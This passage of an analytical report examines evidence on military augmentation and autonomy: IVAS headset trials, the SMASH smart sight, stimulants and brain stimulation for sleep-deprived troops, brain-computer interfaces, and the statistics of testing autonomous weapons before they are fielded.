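Even a tilting treadmill has no rocks, mud or ditches. A powered exoskeleton has to push at the right moment in each step, which is harder when steps vary, while its weight stays the same on any surface. If the motors of the 3-kilogram device save 10 per cent of walking energy on a treadmill but only 5 per cent on broken ground, the 6 per cent added by its weight cancels the saving there, and walking with the device takes 1.06 × 0.95 = 1.007 times as much energy as walking without it.

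A better military trial would send soldiers over a fixed cross-country route with a full load, then have them shoot. It would record their time, energy use, falls and hits. Injuries need a separate study lasting months, because stress fractures develop over many marches. Learning to use the device should not delay such trials much, since the ankle-exoskeleton researchers judged 90 minutes of practice over three sessions enough for people to adapt fully.

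### IVAS on the range and in the field

The US Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS) shows the risk of buying a device before testing it realistically. IVAS was an infantry version of Microsoft's HoloLens goggles. It displayed navigation data, thermal and low-light images, and the picture from a rifle-mounted sight in front of the wearer's eyes. Each soldier also carried a computer, a data radio and three batteries. The Army intended to equip more than 100,000 soldiers with the system.

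The main operational test of IVAS took place at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, in May and June 2022. Soldiers carried out two 72-hour company missions with IVAS and one with their existing equipment. They also fired with each on three ranges, by day and night. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, reported the results in *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*. The company was more successful in its missions with the existing equipment. On the range where pairs of soldiers moved and fired together, they hit fewer targets with IVAS and took longer to engage them.

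Most of the soldiers who wore the goggles reported at least one physical symptom, such as nausea, headache, eyestrain, dizziness or neck strain. Stars and Stripes (2022) reported that more than 80 per cent of those who felt discomfort did so within three hours, a small part of a 72-hour mission. Soldiers also complained that they could not tell friend from foe, that the low-light picture was poor and that the goggles limited their peripheral vision. They preferred their existing night-vision devices.

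Only one mission used the old equipment, so weather or luck could have affected the comparison, but the shooting results and the soldiers' opinions support the same conclusion. In another round of tests, DOT&E found that the headset helped soldiers keep formation while moving and detect opponents they would otherwise have missed. It was least useful indoors, at night and in close contact with the enemy, where infantry most need help. An average score across all tasks would have hidden these differences.

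### Ten thousand headsets in storage

The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Army’s Integrated Visual Augmentation System* (2022) reports that the Army surveyed soldiers about IVAS throughout its development. But the Army had never set a minimum level of soldier acceptance, so no survey result could count as a failure. Janes reported that the auditors warned the Army could waste up to $21.88 billion on a system soldiers might not want to use. The Army disagreed with their recommendations or left them partly unresolved.

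The Pentagon had already authorised the purchase of up to 10,000 headsets in December 2020. After the 2022 test, the Army planned to field 5,000 of version 1.0 and 5,000 of an improved version 1.1. It never operationally tested version 1.1, according to the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Nearly 10,000 headsets are now obsolete and in storage. Total spending was about $1.8 billion, or roughly $180,000 per headset produced, according to Nieberg's *The Army bought 10,000 IVAS headsets. Soldiers won’t use them* (2026).

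GAO says the last version, 1.2, did not adequately fix the poor low-light performance or the weight on the helmet. An Army spokesperson told Nieberg that it did improve the low-light sensor and reliability sufficiently, but cost too much to produce at scale. The 2024 trials cannot settle this disagreement because, as DOT&E noted, the Army did not intend them to reproduce operational conditions. An operational assessment planned for April 2025 might have done so, but the Army cancelled it that month, when the contract passed from Microsoft to the defence company Anduril.

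### The successor programme

The Army replaced IVAS with Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC) and hired several companies to build competing prototypes. DefenseScoop's *Anduril redesigns tech for Army's Soldier Borne Mission Command program* (2026) names Anduril, Rivet and Elbit Systems of America. Rivet makes militarised smart glasses and has delivered its first 70 prototypes, according to Military Times' *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses* (2026).

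Anduril's first design also uses glasses, with a bar of night sensors that folds down over them. Members of the 75th Ranger Regiment tried it near Seattle in the summer of 2026. Anduril then told reporters that the design had validated the basic system but was not right for night use, and that the government had approved a switch to a fully digital night display. This account comes from the company, which was still waiting for the Army's permission to release the Rangers' comments.

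Anduril expects to begin testing the new design in late January or early February 2027, and a production award could follow in fiscal 2028. The display weighs about 110 grams, which should help with the neck strain that IVAS caused, but the soldier also carries a computer, a battery and a controller. This time, soldiers are trying out prototypes before the Army buys thousands of them. Finding out whether the new headset is better than ordinary night vision will require repeating the 2022 comparison and recording hits, speed and symptoms for both.

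### Directing drones through a headset

SBMC is also meant to let an infantry soldier use drones without looking down at a tablet. In August 2025, soldiers of the 10th Mountain Division tried this with a stand-in system at Camp Beauregard, Louisiana. According to Army photo captions by Montanaro (2025), in *Soldier Borne Mission Command Surrogate System C1M1 2025*, a wearer can give a drone a task, hand it over to someone else and watch its live video. The headset also has three-dimensional maps and instant messaging. A soldier who spots movement behind a hill could therefore use one display to send a drone to look and show the squad what it finds.

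The captions describe what the system can do but not how well it worked. Connecting the parts is hard in practice. At a ten-day exercise in the Mojave Desert, Anduril told DefenseScoop that its Bolt-M drone was connected to the Army's prototype command network. Of the soldiers the reporters interviewed, some said the drones they tested were not connected to it, and others did not know.

The display also draws attention away from everything else the soldier has to watch. Another of Montanaro's captions describes a platoon leader talking to squad leaders by radio while using the headset. A soldier who looks at drone video for five seconds in every thirty spends a sixth of the time not watching the surroundings, and at walking pace covers about seven metres during each look. Keeping the head up helps only if the soldier is looking at the ground ahead rather than at the video.

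Better controls can shorten these interactions. Anduril says it cut some functions from 21 button presses to two and lets the wearer clear the display at once. At half a second a press, that saves more than nine seconds per interaction, which makes a large difference in the fan-out formula. Rivet wants soldiers to be able to give AI agents spoken orders in ordinary language, such as asking a drone to circle over a hill and send back video. Speech is quick, but the soldier still has to check that the drone has gone to the right hill and, whatever the interface, needs time to understand what the video shows.

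Armies can directly measure how much directing a drone distracts soldiers from their surroundings. Soldiers would patrol a course with hidden targets while directing a drone by headset, directing it by tablet, or with no drone at all. Testers would compare how many nearby targets the soldiers miss in each condition to measure the distraction, and how many distant targets they find to measure the drone's benefit.

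### How a computer-aided sight times the shot

A rifle bullet averaging 800 metres per second takes a quarter of a second to travel 200 metres. A drone crossing at 100 km/h moves about seven metres in that time, so the shooter has to aim that far ahead of a target smaller than a dinner tray. A drone flying straight at the shooter at the same speed covers the 200 metres in about seven seconds.

The SMASH sight, made by Smart Shooter, does this calculation for the soldier in steps described by Janes (2022). Software analyses the image in the sight, finds a possible target and draws a box around it. The soldier selects and locks on to the target with a switch on the front of the rifle. The rifle then fires only when the sight is aligned to hit, including the lead for a moving target. This delays shots that the soldier would have fired too early because of tiredness or a flinch.

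The software therefore controls when the weapon fires, while the soldier still chooses the target and decides to shoot it. American policy counts this as semi-autonomous. The soldier also remains responsible for identifying the target, since a box around a drone does not show whose drone it is. The same applies to people on the ground, whom the sight can also target. The box may draw the soldier's eye to one person and away from another, so automation bias is possible here too.

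### What the hit rates show

In a two-day Dutch army trial in Austria, soldiers shot at 67 hovering or moving drones at ranges of up to 200 metres in harsh weather. They hit all 67, with up to three locked shots at each drone, according to a statement by the manufacturer, Smart Shooter, reported in Shephard Media's *Dutch troops conduct more SMASH C-UAS trials*. The test results are good, but they do not support the former chief executive's claim, reported by Task & Purpose, that the weapon fires "only when it's a guaranteed hit".

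If each shot has a 65 per cent chance of hitting and the shots are independent, three shots will hit a drone at least once 96 per cent of the time, and the chance of 67 such successes in a row is about one in twenty. The Dutch result is therefore compatible with about a third of shots missing. That may still be excellent for a rifle, but a soldier facing several drones at once may not have time for three shots at each.

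The reported result also includes no comparison with soldiers using ordinary sights, so it does not show how many of the hits were due to the computer. Shooting at a drone on a range differs from combat, where the drone may dive at the shooter.

American trials of the SMASH sight have produced more experience than data. US special operations forces began testing it in Syria in 2019, and the Army is now fielding the 2000LE version more widely, according to Army Recognition. In June 2026 Army Reserve soldiers assessed the sight at an exercise in Mississippi. Yates (2026), in *75th USARIC Technology Assessment Teams evaluate C-sUAS at OSJ 26*, writes that the sight's technology guarantees first-round hits, but does not report hit rates. A trainer from Smart Shooter briefed the assessors. That is a sensible way to learn how the sight works, but a decision to buy it should be based on scores from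 people with no connection to the seller.

### Weight, radio signals and training

Separate programmes develop these devices, but one soldier may end up using all of them. The SMASH 2000L weighs about 1.1 kilograms, according to heise online, and the soldier holds it out in front of the body. If a headset with its computer and batteries adds another 1.2 kilograms, the two devices cancel the entire 4.6 per cent saving from the exoskeleton in the earlier example. Testing each device alone would miss this, so at least one trial should use the full kit, including enough batteries for a mission of realistic length.

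Devices that transmit create a danger that tests on a shooting range do not reveal, because an enemy with direction-finding equipment can locate a radio signal and fire at its source. IVAS used a radio to share data across a whole company, and DOT&E put its findings on electronic warfare in a classified annex. Sergeant Andrew Brush, who leads a reconnaissance squad, said in EIN Presswire's *101st Airborne Division Soldiers and Equipment participate in BattleLab 26.2* (2026) that scouts now have to think about the signals their digital devices emit. Networked equipment need not make a unit easier to detect, however. DefenseScoop reported that newer network gear let a brigade in Europe spread out with a lower electronic footprint. A trial can measure the risk by giving an opposing team direction finders and timing how long it takes to locate a unit with its headsets on and with them off. A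 sight that does all its calculations on the rifle does not need to transmit, but it would lose that advantage if the army linked it to a wider sensor network.

Training can bias a comparison for or against new equipment. Soldiers who get a new sight usually also get several days of instruction and live firing, so some of their improvement will come from practice. With IVAS, the bias may have gone the other way, because soldiers had far more experience with their old night-vision devices than with the new headset.

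An army could test the effects of training and equipment separately by dividing soldiers at random into four groups: one with ordinary sights and normal training, one with ordinary sights and extra training, one with the new sight and normal training, and one with both the new sight and extra training. All four would shoot at the same drones. If extra training with ordinary sights raises the hit rate from 20 to 35 per cent, and the new sight with normal training raises it to 40, the sight adds only five points more than the training does. The army can then compare the price of the sights with the price of the ammunition for the extra training.

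## Judging stimulants, brain stimulation and brain-computer interfaces

Even before soldiers fall asleep on watch, sleep loss slows their reactions, narrows their attention and causes lapses, moments when they fail to respond at all. *Short-Term Fatigue Management* (Caldwell, 2003) cites research that likens 17 hours awake to a blood alcohol level of 0.05 per cent and 24 hours to 0.10 per cent. When sleep is impossible, armed forces usually use stimulant drugs. Two newer, electrical methods are transcranial stimulation, which passes a weak current through the scalp, and brain-computer interfaces.

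### How the three main stimulants work

While a person is awake, a chemical called adenosine builds up in the brain and makes them sleepy. Caffeine blocks the receptors that adenosine acts on, so the person feels less tired and performs better but still needs sleep. Dextroamphetamine makes nerve cells release more dopamine and noradrenaline, which raise alertness and motivation. Modafinil also affects dopamine and several other chemical messengers, but researchers do not know exactly how it keeps people awake.

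For planning a mission, the main difference between caffeine and modafinil is how long they last. Caffeine peaks within two hours, and the body clears half of it in four to six hours. Modafinil peaks after two to four hours, and the body takes 12 to 15 hours to clear half of it, according to *Effects of modafinil and caffeine on night-time vigilance of air force crewmembers* (Wingelaar-Jagt, Bottenheft and colleagues, 2022). A dose of modafinil at midnight can keep a pilot alert until morning, but it may still be working when the pilot has a chance to sleep.

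*Modafinil as a replacement for dextroamphetamine for sustaining alertness* (Estrada, Kelley and colleagues, 2012) said that all the US services authorised dextroamphetamine for aircrew, but that its potential for abuse was a concern. By 2019, *Sleep in the United States Military* described the drug as no longer authorised, citing Air Force rules. The air forces of the United States, France, India and Singapore have approved modafinil.

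### Trials on sleep-deprived troops

The best summary of the caffeine evidence is *Acute caffeine supplementation as a nutrition-based strategy* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of seven randomised, placebo-controlled trials. It reports each result as a standardised mean difference, the gap between the caffeine and placebo averages divided by the normal spread of scores. Caffeine improved vigilance and reaction speed by 0.73, complex thinking by 0.54 and military tasks by 0.45. The average soldier on caffeine therefore did better than about 77 per cent of those on placebo in vigilance and reaction speed, and better than about 67 per cent in military tasks.

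Four of the trials give an idea of the conditions:

| Participants | Caffeine | Time awake | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 US Navy SEAL trainees | One 300 mg capsule | About 72 hours | Better visual vigilance and faster reactions |
| 20 Canadian riflemen | 600 mg of gum in three doses | 22 hours | Faster engagement of targets, but no better precision |
| 31 special-forces soldiers | 200 mg of gum at 2, 4 and 6 a.m. | One night | Better vigilance and a faster 6.3 km run |
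| 32 Dutch air force staff | One 300 mg capsule at midnight | 17 hours at the time of the dose | Fewer lapses |

Caffeine helps most with staying attentive and responding quickly, and least with fine aim. *Sleep in the United States Military* reports that doses of 200 and 300 mg improved SEAL trainees' shooting accuracy, but Wang and colleagues found the accuracy results inconsistent across trials.

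The pooled figures are probably less certain than they look. Two of the seven papers each describe 20 special-forces soldiers with the same average age, doses and dosing times, so they probably report the same trial. The meta-analysis also counted several measurements from the same people as separate estimates, which makes the results seem more consistent than those of independent trials would. Most participants came from elite units, and only five were women. These problems cast little doubt on whether caffeine works, but they make its exact effect on an ordinary infantry company hard to predict.

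The strongest military evidence on dextroamphetamine comes from pilots. Caldwell combined five placebo-controlled experiments, four with dextroamphetamine and one with modafinil, on 34 Black Hawk helicopter pilots. The pilots stayed awake for about 40 hours and took three doses overnight, each 10 mg of dextroamphetamine or 200 mg of modafinil. They flew set manoeuvres before and during the sleepless period, and a computer scored them from 0 to 100 on how closely they held heading, height and speed. On placebo, their flying got sharply worse after 1 a.m. and was worst around 9 a.m. On either drug, it stayed at or above its normal level.

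But the average gain was small. Over all eight flights, the pilots scored 63.4 on a stimulant and 61.8 on placebo. Three of the flights were before they had lost any sleep, so the gain averaged about 2.6 points across the other five. Rare but serious failures can be lost in an average, and in a few cases a pilot fell asleep during a manoeuvre. The benefit was also smaller in a real helicopter than in the simulator, probably because real danger helps keep a tired pilot alert.

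The drugs differ little at first in experiments that compare them directly. In *Performance and alertness effects of caffeine, dextroamphetamine, and modafinil during sleep deprivation* (2005), 48 young adults took 600 mg of caffeine, 20 mg of dextroamphetamine, 400 mg of modafinil or a placebo after 64 hours awake. All three drugs restored simple reactions and alertness about equally for two to four hours. In the Dutch trial, which gave 200 mg of modafinil or 300 mg of caffeine at midnight, both drugs improved reactions by 2 a.m., but by 8 a.m. modafinil was working better. Between 3 and 8 a.m. the median blood level of caffeine fell by 36 per cent, while the modafinil level did not change.

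*Subjective effects of modafinil in military fighter pilots during deployment* (Wingelaar-Jagt, Wingelaar and colleagues, 2022) reports that Dutch fighter pilots felt a benefit from modafinil on 95 per cent of 192 flights, but the pilots knew what they had taken and there was no placebo. *Efficacy of Fatigue Countermeasures on Cognitive Performance and Operational Safety* (Alzahrani, Alessa and colleagues, 2025) describes a controlled trial in which 12 military pilots stayed awake for 27 hours and modafinil did not restore their flying accuracy. This conflicts with Caldwell's results, but with so few pilots in each study, chance or differences in the flying tasks could explain the discrepancy.

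### Little benefit for rested soldiers

Nearly all of these results concern restoring lost performance, so the size of the effect depends on how far a person's performance had fallen. Alzahrani and colleagues report that Dutch researchers found the largest gains from stimulants in people especially vulnerable to fatigue.

In people who have slept, modafinil does very little. *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer*, which pooled 19 trials of single doses, found an average effect of 0.10. With an effect of that size, the average person on the drug would do better than 54 per cent of those on placebo, compared with 50 per cent if the drug had no effect. Caffeine has a better record on dull watch-keeping tasks. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* describes an experiment in which 200 mg helped 24 rested young men notice more signals and respond faster over two hours.

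Stimulants may worsen performance on harder problems. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) gave volunteers dextroamphetamine, modafinil, methylphenidate or a placebo and asked them to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit within a weight limit. People on the drugs spent longer and tried more combinations, but ended up with less valuable sets. Their searches were more random, and some people who did best on placebo fell below average on the drugs. Planning a route or allocating drones to targets is closer to this task than to pressing a button when a light appears, so giving stimulants to a rested planning staff could make them work harder but produce worse plans.

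### Overconfidence

Soldiers who know they are tired can ask for relief or check their work twice. A drug that restores confidence more than ability removes that protection. In 1997, Baranski and Pigeau asked sleep-deprived people to judge their own performance. Those on placebo or dextroamphetamine judged it accurately, but those on modafinil overestimated it, especially two to four hours after a dose, when the drug is near its peak.

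Later evidence supports the same conclusion but is weaker. In *Effects of modafinil on simulator driving and self-assessment of driving*, 16 people drove a simulator after a night without sleep. Modafinil helped them stay in their lane but helped less with speed control and reactions, and it may have made them overconfident on short trips.

Van Cutsem, Van Puyvelde and colleagues (2025), in *Stable interindividual differences in modafinil's effect on vigilance during sleep deprivation*, tested 11 Belgian student pilots through a sleepless night. At 4 a.m. they averaged three lapses in a ten-minute test on modafinil and 12 on placebo. On placebo, the pilots' ratings of their own performance correlated with their reaction times (−0.35 for predictions and −0.47 for ratings afterwards). On modafinil there was no significant correlation. The drug may have impaired their self-knowledge, but the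 result could also have arisen because reaction times varied much less on modafinil, which left fewer differences for the ratings to track.

Dextroamphetamine did better in Baranski and Pigeau's test, but it seemed to make people worse at some planning and reasoning tasks in the 64-hour comparison. It also has the worst reputation, partly because of the 2002 Tarnak Farm bombing, in which an American pilot who had taken it killed four Canadian soldiers. A force that issues any of these drugs should test crews' decision-making as well as their reactions, and should not clear pilots to fly just because they feel alert.

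### Transcranial stimulation

Transcranial direct current stimulation sends one or two milliamps between electrodes on the head, usually for 10 to 30 minutes. The current is too weak to make neurons fire, but researchers think it slightly shifts the voltage across their membranes, so that neurons under the positive electrode fire more readily and connections in use at the time grow stronger. Researchers dispute how much current reaches the brain. Measurements in human cadavers by Vöröslakos and colleagues (2018) suggested that skin and skull divert about three quarters of the current.

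The US Air Force Research Laboratory produced some of the most promising results for brain stimulation. Nelson, McKinley and colleagues (2014) stimulated the front of the brain in 19 people during a long, monotonous monitoring task, and the participants detected more targets than with sham stimulation. McIntire and colleagues (2014) kept 30 people awake for 30 hours and gave ten of them stimulation, ten caffeine gum and ten neither. Stimulation prevented the usual decline in vigilance and left people feeling less tired than caffeine did. The laboratory also reported that stimulation helped people learn to find targets in radar images.

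Experiments that compare two groups of ten people are too small to support much confidence in their results. At that size, a difference has to reach about 0.94 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.2, the experiment would find a significant result only about 7 per cent of the time, and any significant benefit it found would be at least 4.7 times the true effect. Journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect, so the published average can be large even if the true effect is tiny. Detecting an effect of 0.2 reliably would take nearly 400 people in each group.

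Brain stimulation is also harder to placebo-control than a pill. Sham stimulation normally turns the current on for about 30 seconds, to cause the same initial tingling, and then turns it off. Someone who still feels an itch ten minutes later may guess that they are getting real stimulation and try harder. That extra effort alone could improve performance on a vigilance task, where motivation matters a great deal.

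Much of the effect disappeared when researchers pooled the wider literature. Horvath, Forte and Carter (2015) found no reliable effect of a single session on thinking in healthy people, using outcomes that at least two research groups had measured. Critics replied that they had combined experiments with different currents and electrode positions, which could hide a real effect. Medina and Cason (2017) avoided part of that problem by examining the distribution of p-values among significant results. A real effect should produce many p-values far below the usual threshold for significance, and they did not find this pattern. Neither analysis proves that stimulation never works, and neither focused on sleep-deprived troops. But caffeine gum is cheap and has better evidence behind it, so a force has no good reason to issue stimulation headsets before a large trial, preferably run by a laboratory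 that did not develop the method.

### Reading signals from the brain

A brain-computer interface can read signals from inside or outside the skull. Implanted electrodes sit close enough to detect individual neurons firing. Scalp electrodes pick up the combined activity of enormous numbers of neurons, weakened and blurred by bone and skin, and blinking or clenching the jaw produces a stronger signal than most brain activity does. Software can make scalp readings more reliable by collecting the signal for longer, but each command then takes more time. Implants give faster and more precise control but require brain surgery, which is hard to justify for a healthy soldier.

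DARPA's Cognitive Technology Threat Warning System used scalp signals to detect what the wearer had noticed, without the wearer having to issue a command. Its software picked out possible threats in images from a wide-angle 120-megapixel camera and flashed them, about ten a second, at a watcher wearing an electrode cap. When people notice something significant, their brains produce a characteristic change in voltage about 300 milliseconds later, known as the P300. The system kept the images that caused a P300 and discarded the rest.

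In tests that DARPA described in 2012, the camera and software alone gave 810 false alarms an hour. Adding the watcher cut this to five, while the system recognised 91 per cent of targets. The task suited the method well because people can recognise a vehicle or a figure in a fraction of a second. The P300 shows only that an image caught the watcher's attention, so someone still has to look again and decide whether the figure is hostile. Because image-recognition software has improved greatly since 2012, a new test would need to compare the watcher with current software.

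### Brain control of aircraft and robots

Brain-control demonstrations have attracted more attention. In 2015 DARPA revealed that Jan Scheuermann, a paralysed woman with electrodes in her brain, had flown a simulated F-35. In 2018 it said that another paralysed volunteer, Nathan Copeland, had directed three simulated aircraft at once and received signals back from them. Because the aircraft were simulated, neither volunteer had to deal with jamming, g-forces or enemy fire.

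The Australian Army has tried an external brain-computer interface. A soldier wearing a mixed-reality headset and sensors on the back of the head directed a four-legged robot by looking at flickering squares in the display. Each square flickered differently, so the software could work out from the brain's visual response which one the soldier was looking at. The soldier had nine commands, and selecting one took about two seconds, with accuracy of up to 94 per cent.

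Engineers compare such devices by their information rate, measured in bits per second. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options, and choosing among nine takes 3.2 bits. Allowing for errors at 94 per cent accuracy, each of the soldier's commands carried about 2.7 bits, or 1.3 bits per second. Here is how that compares with other ways of controlling a machine:

| Method | Approximate rate, bits per second |
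|---|---|
| Scalp sensors, nine robot commands | 1.3 |
| Scalp sensors, 40-character flickering keyboard (Chen and colleagues, 2015) | Up to 5.3 |
| Implant, moving a cursor (Neuralink, 2024) | 8 |
| Hand on a computer mouse, similar cursor task | 10 |
| Ordinary speech | 39 |

The rates come from different tasks, so only large differences between them are informative. Even so, a healthy soldier who can speak or has a free hand gains no speed from any of these interfaces. The two scalp systems depend on where the person is looking, which an eye-tracking camera could detect without recording brain activity.

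Brain-computer interfaces for people who cannot move or speak have improved quickly. Card and colleagues (2024) enabled a man with a paralysing disease to communicate at about 32 words a minute, with 97.5 per cent of the words correct. Ordinary conversation runs at about 160 words a minute. In 2025 the same research group turned his brain signals into a synthetic voice within about a fortieth of a second, but listeners understood only around 60 per cent of the words. Willsey and colleagues (2025) decoded a paralysed man's intended finger movements well enough for him to fly a simulated quadcopter through an obstacle course. This is much closer to drone piloting than choosing from nine squares is, but a healthy pilot could do the same with a hand controller, without surgery.

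Errors matter more with weapons than with text, where a wrong word can be corrected in the next sentence. At 94 per cent accuracy, about one command in 17 is wrong, and a soldier who has to confirm each command loses much of the speed. Brain control makes most sense for an injured operator, or for a simple, reversible instruction when both hands are busy and speaking would give away a position.

### Whether augmentation lets people keep pace with machines

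In his 2010 letter, the US Air Force chief scientist argued that drugs, implants and closer links with machines would help people cope with faster decisions. The Belfer Center now urges more federal spending on neural interfaces and warns that rivals are moving ahead. It quotes Russian military scientists who foresee soldiers "controlling combat equipment through neural signals". Competition may justify research, but a rival's ambitions don't show that the devices work.

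One problem with the claim is that entering commands may take up little of a supervisor's time. Suppose a supervisor needs 20 seconds to deal with a drone: three to find the right display, ten to understand the situation, five to decide and two to enter the command. A brain interface that made the last step instantaneous would save two seconds. If each drone can work alone for two minutes, the fan-out would rise from 7 to 7.7, which is not enough for one more drone. A display that halved the time needed to understand the situation would raise the fan-out to 9.

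Sending information straight into the brain would not obviously help either. Zheng and Meister (2025), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human senses take in about a billion bits per second, while people think and act at only about 10. If that is roughly right, the bottleneck lies between the senses and the decision, and a new input channel would add information when people already take in far more than they can process.

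Stimulants leave people far slower than software that reacts in milliseconds. In the Belgian trial, pilots at 4 a.m. reacted an average of 50 milliseconds faster on modafinil than on placebo, close to their daytime speed. That could prevent an accident on a night flight, but it makes no practical difference to someone who has 100 seconds to understand a missile warning.

The argument for augmentation is stronger for tasks that require almost no understanding, such as pressing "abort" when a particular shape appears. An interface that detected recognition before the hand moved might save a few tenths of a second. But those are also the tasks that software can most easily do by itself. When people are kept involved for their judgment, they need time to think, and a faster way to send the answer does little to shorten that time.

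### Augmentation in nuclear command

Saving seconds could be most tempting and most dangerous in nuclear command. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States can launch a land-based missile within five minutes of a president's decision, and a submarine-based missile within 15. Its article describes hypothetical brain interfaces that could let advisers receive data and an AI system's recommendations directly, launch crews receive and authenticate orders through a network, and an early-warning officer receive an alarm straight into the brain.

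The last case is the most worrying. Stanislav Petrov had time to doubt the Soviet warning system in 1983 because its alarm clearly came from outside him and he could compare it with what he knew. An officer who received the same warning through an implant might find it hard to tell the machine's conclusion from their own. Advisers could defer to a recommendation for similar reasons, and a hacked or faulty network could spread one error to a whole launch crew. Saving five seconds would shorten a five-minute process by less than 2 per cent, a benefit so small that even a modest risk of a mistaken launch outweighs it. No one has built such a system, so these are arguments about design rather than findings.

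The case for augmentation is better when it protects judgment. Missile crews on long alerts have reported hallucinations, slowed movements and poor vigilance. Wearable sensors could detect some of these problems early and prompt a commander to send in a rested replacement. The sensors would need testing for false alarms, since wrongly removing an officer during a crisis would also be dangerous. They would also need security testing, since an enemy could learn a great deal from a crew's medical data. Caffeine might also help a tired officer notice a warning. Modafinil is a harder choice because it may distort an officer's sense of how well they are thinking, which they need when deciding whether to believe an alarm.

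## Testing an autonomous weapon before it is fielded

When nobody will have time to check a weapon's choices during an attack, people have to test the weapon beforehand. That testing can never be complete if the software must cope with situations its designers did not foresee. Testers can still find out where the weapon works, roughly how often it fails and what makes failures more common. A force can then use the weapon only in places where there is good evidence that it works.

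### Why testers cannot try everything

Suppose a drone's behaviour depended on only 20 yes-or-no conditions, such as whether it is raining and whether the target is moving. That gives 2^20 combinations, about a million. At ten minutes each, testing them all would take 20 years, and ten more conditions would raise that to more than 20,000 years. A camera's input varies far more. The number of possible 640-by-480-pixel greyscale images, with 256 shades per pixel, has about 740,000 digits.

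Most of those images are meaningless noise, but testers still cannot safely assume that software which works on a few inputs will behave similarly on those in between. Engineers in other fields can make that assumption. For example, a wing that holds at four tonnes and at six will hold at five. Lee Pike, a verification researcher, told FlightGlobal that changing a single bit can completely change what a program does, and that exhaustively testing an autonomous aircraft would take longer than the universe has existed.

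In *Technology Horizons* (2010), Werner Dahm, the US Air Force's chief scientist, treated testing as the main obstacle to autonomy. He wrote that testers could try only an insignificant fraction of the possible inputs, and that the new methods needed for certification might take a decade or more to develop. Meanwhile, an adversary willing to skip certification could field weapons with greater autonomy sooner.

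Fifteen years later, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) still lists not knowing how a system will perform in untested scenarios among the main difficulties. It also points out that removing the operator shifts responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, developer and tester.

Mathematical proof can replace some testing. For example, engineers can prove that a program never arms the warhead outside a given boundary, provided the position it receives is correct. They cannot prove that the program recognises tanks, because nobody can write an exact definition of a tank in pixels.

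### From written limits to staged fielding

Testers first state the conditions in which the weapon will be used. For a drone that hunts armoured vehicles, these might be daylight, clear air and a strip of land that civilians have left. According to the guidebook, requirements for autonomous systems are often too broad, too narrow or impossible to test. No drone can clearly fail a requirement to "recognise enemy vehicles reliably", so testers need a measurable one, such as "mislabel fewer than 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles at 300 to 1,000 metres".

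Simulation comes next because it is cheap. Testers can fly thousands of virtual missions, varying the light, the terrain and the target's behaviour, and use software to search for the combinations that cause failures. But a simulator contains only what its designers thought of, so testers need to compare its predictions with real flights. If it predicts that fog will hide 5 per cent of targets and fog hides 20 per cent in a live trial, testers need to correct the simulator before relying on its other results.

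On a test range, the drone meets real wind, vibration and dirt on the lens. Testers can also combine real and virtual elements, for instance by flying the drone over empty ground while a computer feeds it simulated targets. The complete weapon needs this kind of trial because, the think tank CNAS (2025) warns, a component that scores well on technical measures may not perform well in the field. CNAS also argues that safety rules for tests should reflect the lower risk to life when nobody is aboard. Such rules could let testers push a drone until it crashes on an empty range.

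An opposing team should then try to fool the weapon with nets, decoys, jamming and false signals. This differs from random testing because an enemy looks for weaknesses and repeats whatever works. A failure that occurs in 1 in 1,000 ordinary situations could occur every time once the enemy knows how to cause it.

A drone can perform poorly in combat if its requirements ignore the opponent, as Skydio's X2 did in Ukraine. The American company designed the X2 to US military requirements from the early 2010s, when jamming was rarely a problem in Iraq and Afghanistan. The drone used fixed radio frequencies, and Russian jamming cut its range and broke its links. Skydio told CSIS that it had warned of this weakness. Its staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 while developing a replacement that resists jamming.

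If the weapon passes these tests, a force can field it in stages. At first the software could mark targets but not attack them, while analysts compare its selections with their own. Later it could attack only after an operator confirms the target, and finally it could attack without confirmation in a small area. Throughout these stages, a simple, separate program can monitor the complex one and take over if the weapon leaves its area. Engineers can test this monitor thoroughly because it is small, but it can enforce only limits that it can measure, such as a boundary, and cannot detect that a truck belongs to a farmer.

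Testing has to continue after fielding, because new software, a new camera or a new enemy tactic can make old results obsolete. Engineers can reduce retesting by isolating critical code, such as the part that arms the warhead, so that a change to the map display cannot affect it.

### Three thousand trials without a failure

If a weapon fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, its chance of completing *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To show with 95 per cent confidence that failures are rarer than 1 in 1,000, testers need enough trials that a weapon failing that often would get through them only 5 per cent of the time:

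0.999^*n* = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

As a rule of thumb, if no failures occur, the number of trials needed is three divided by the highest acceptable failure rate. To show with 95% confidence that a weapon fails less than once in 1,000 trials, testers therefore need about 3,000 trials without a failure. With one failure, they need about 4,740 trials to support the same claim, and with two, about 6,300.

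At ten flights a day, 3,000 trials take 300 days. If each flight destroys a drone costing $10,000, roughly the upper limit for a Hornet, the drones alone cost $30 million. Even a weapon that fails on average once in 2,000 flights, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing the series without a failure. To have a 90 per cent chance, it would need a true failure rate of about 1 in 28,000.

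A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is not a very strict standard either. It would mean about ten failures among the 10,000 Hornets that Ukraine used in three months. Those failures would be serious if the drones attacked the wrong vehicles, but trivial if they crashed in fields.

The trials also have to resemble the weapon's actual use. Three thousand flights over one road in sunny weather mostly provide evidence about those conditions. If testers divide the flights equally among ten combinations of weather and terrain, each combination gets 300 flights, enough to show only that its failure rate is below 1 in 100.

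Testers may have to restart a test after a software change. If developers update the recogniser every month, a 300-day test will never finish on the version that troops are using. Earlier flights remain useful evidence about parts that the update cannot affect, such as the engine, but are much weaker evidence about target selection.

Tests of recognition alone can be much faster, since a computer can process 3,000 stored images in minutes. But the images must also be independent, because 3,000 frames of the same bus are closer to one trial than to 3,000.

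### When most alerts are wrong

Suppose a recogniser catches 95 per cent of military vehicles and mislabels 2 per cent of civilian ones as military. How often its alerts are right depends on where it is looking:

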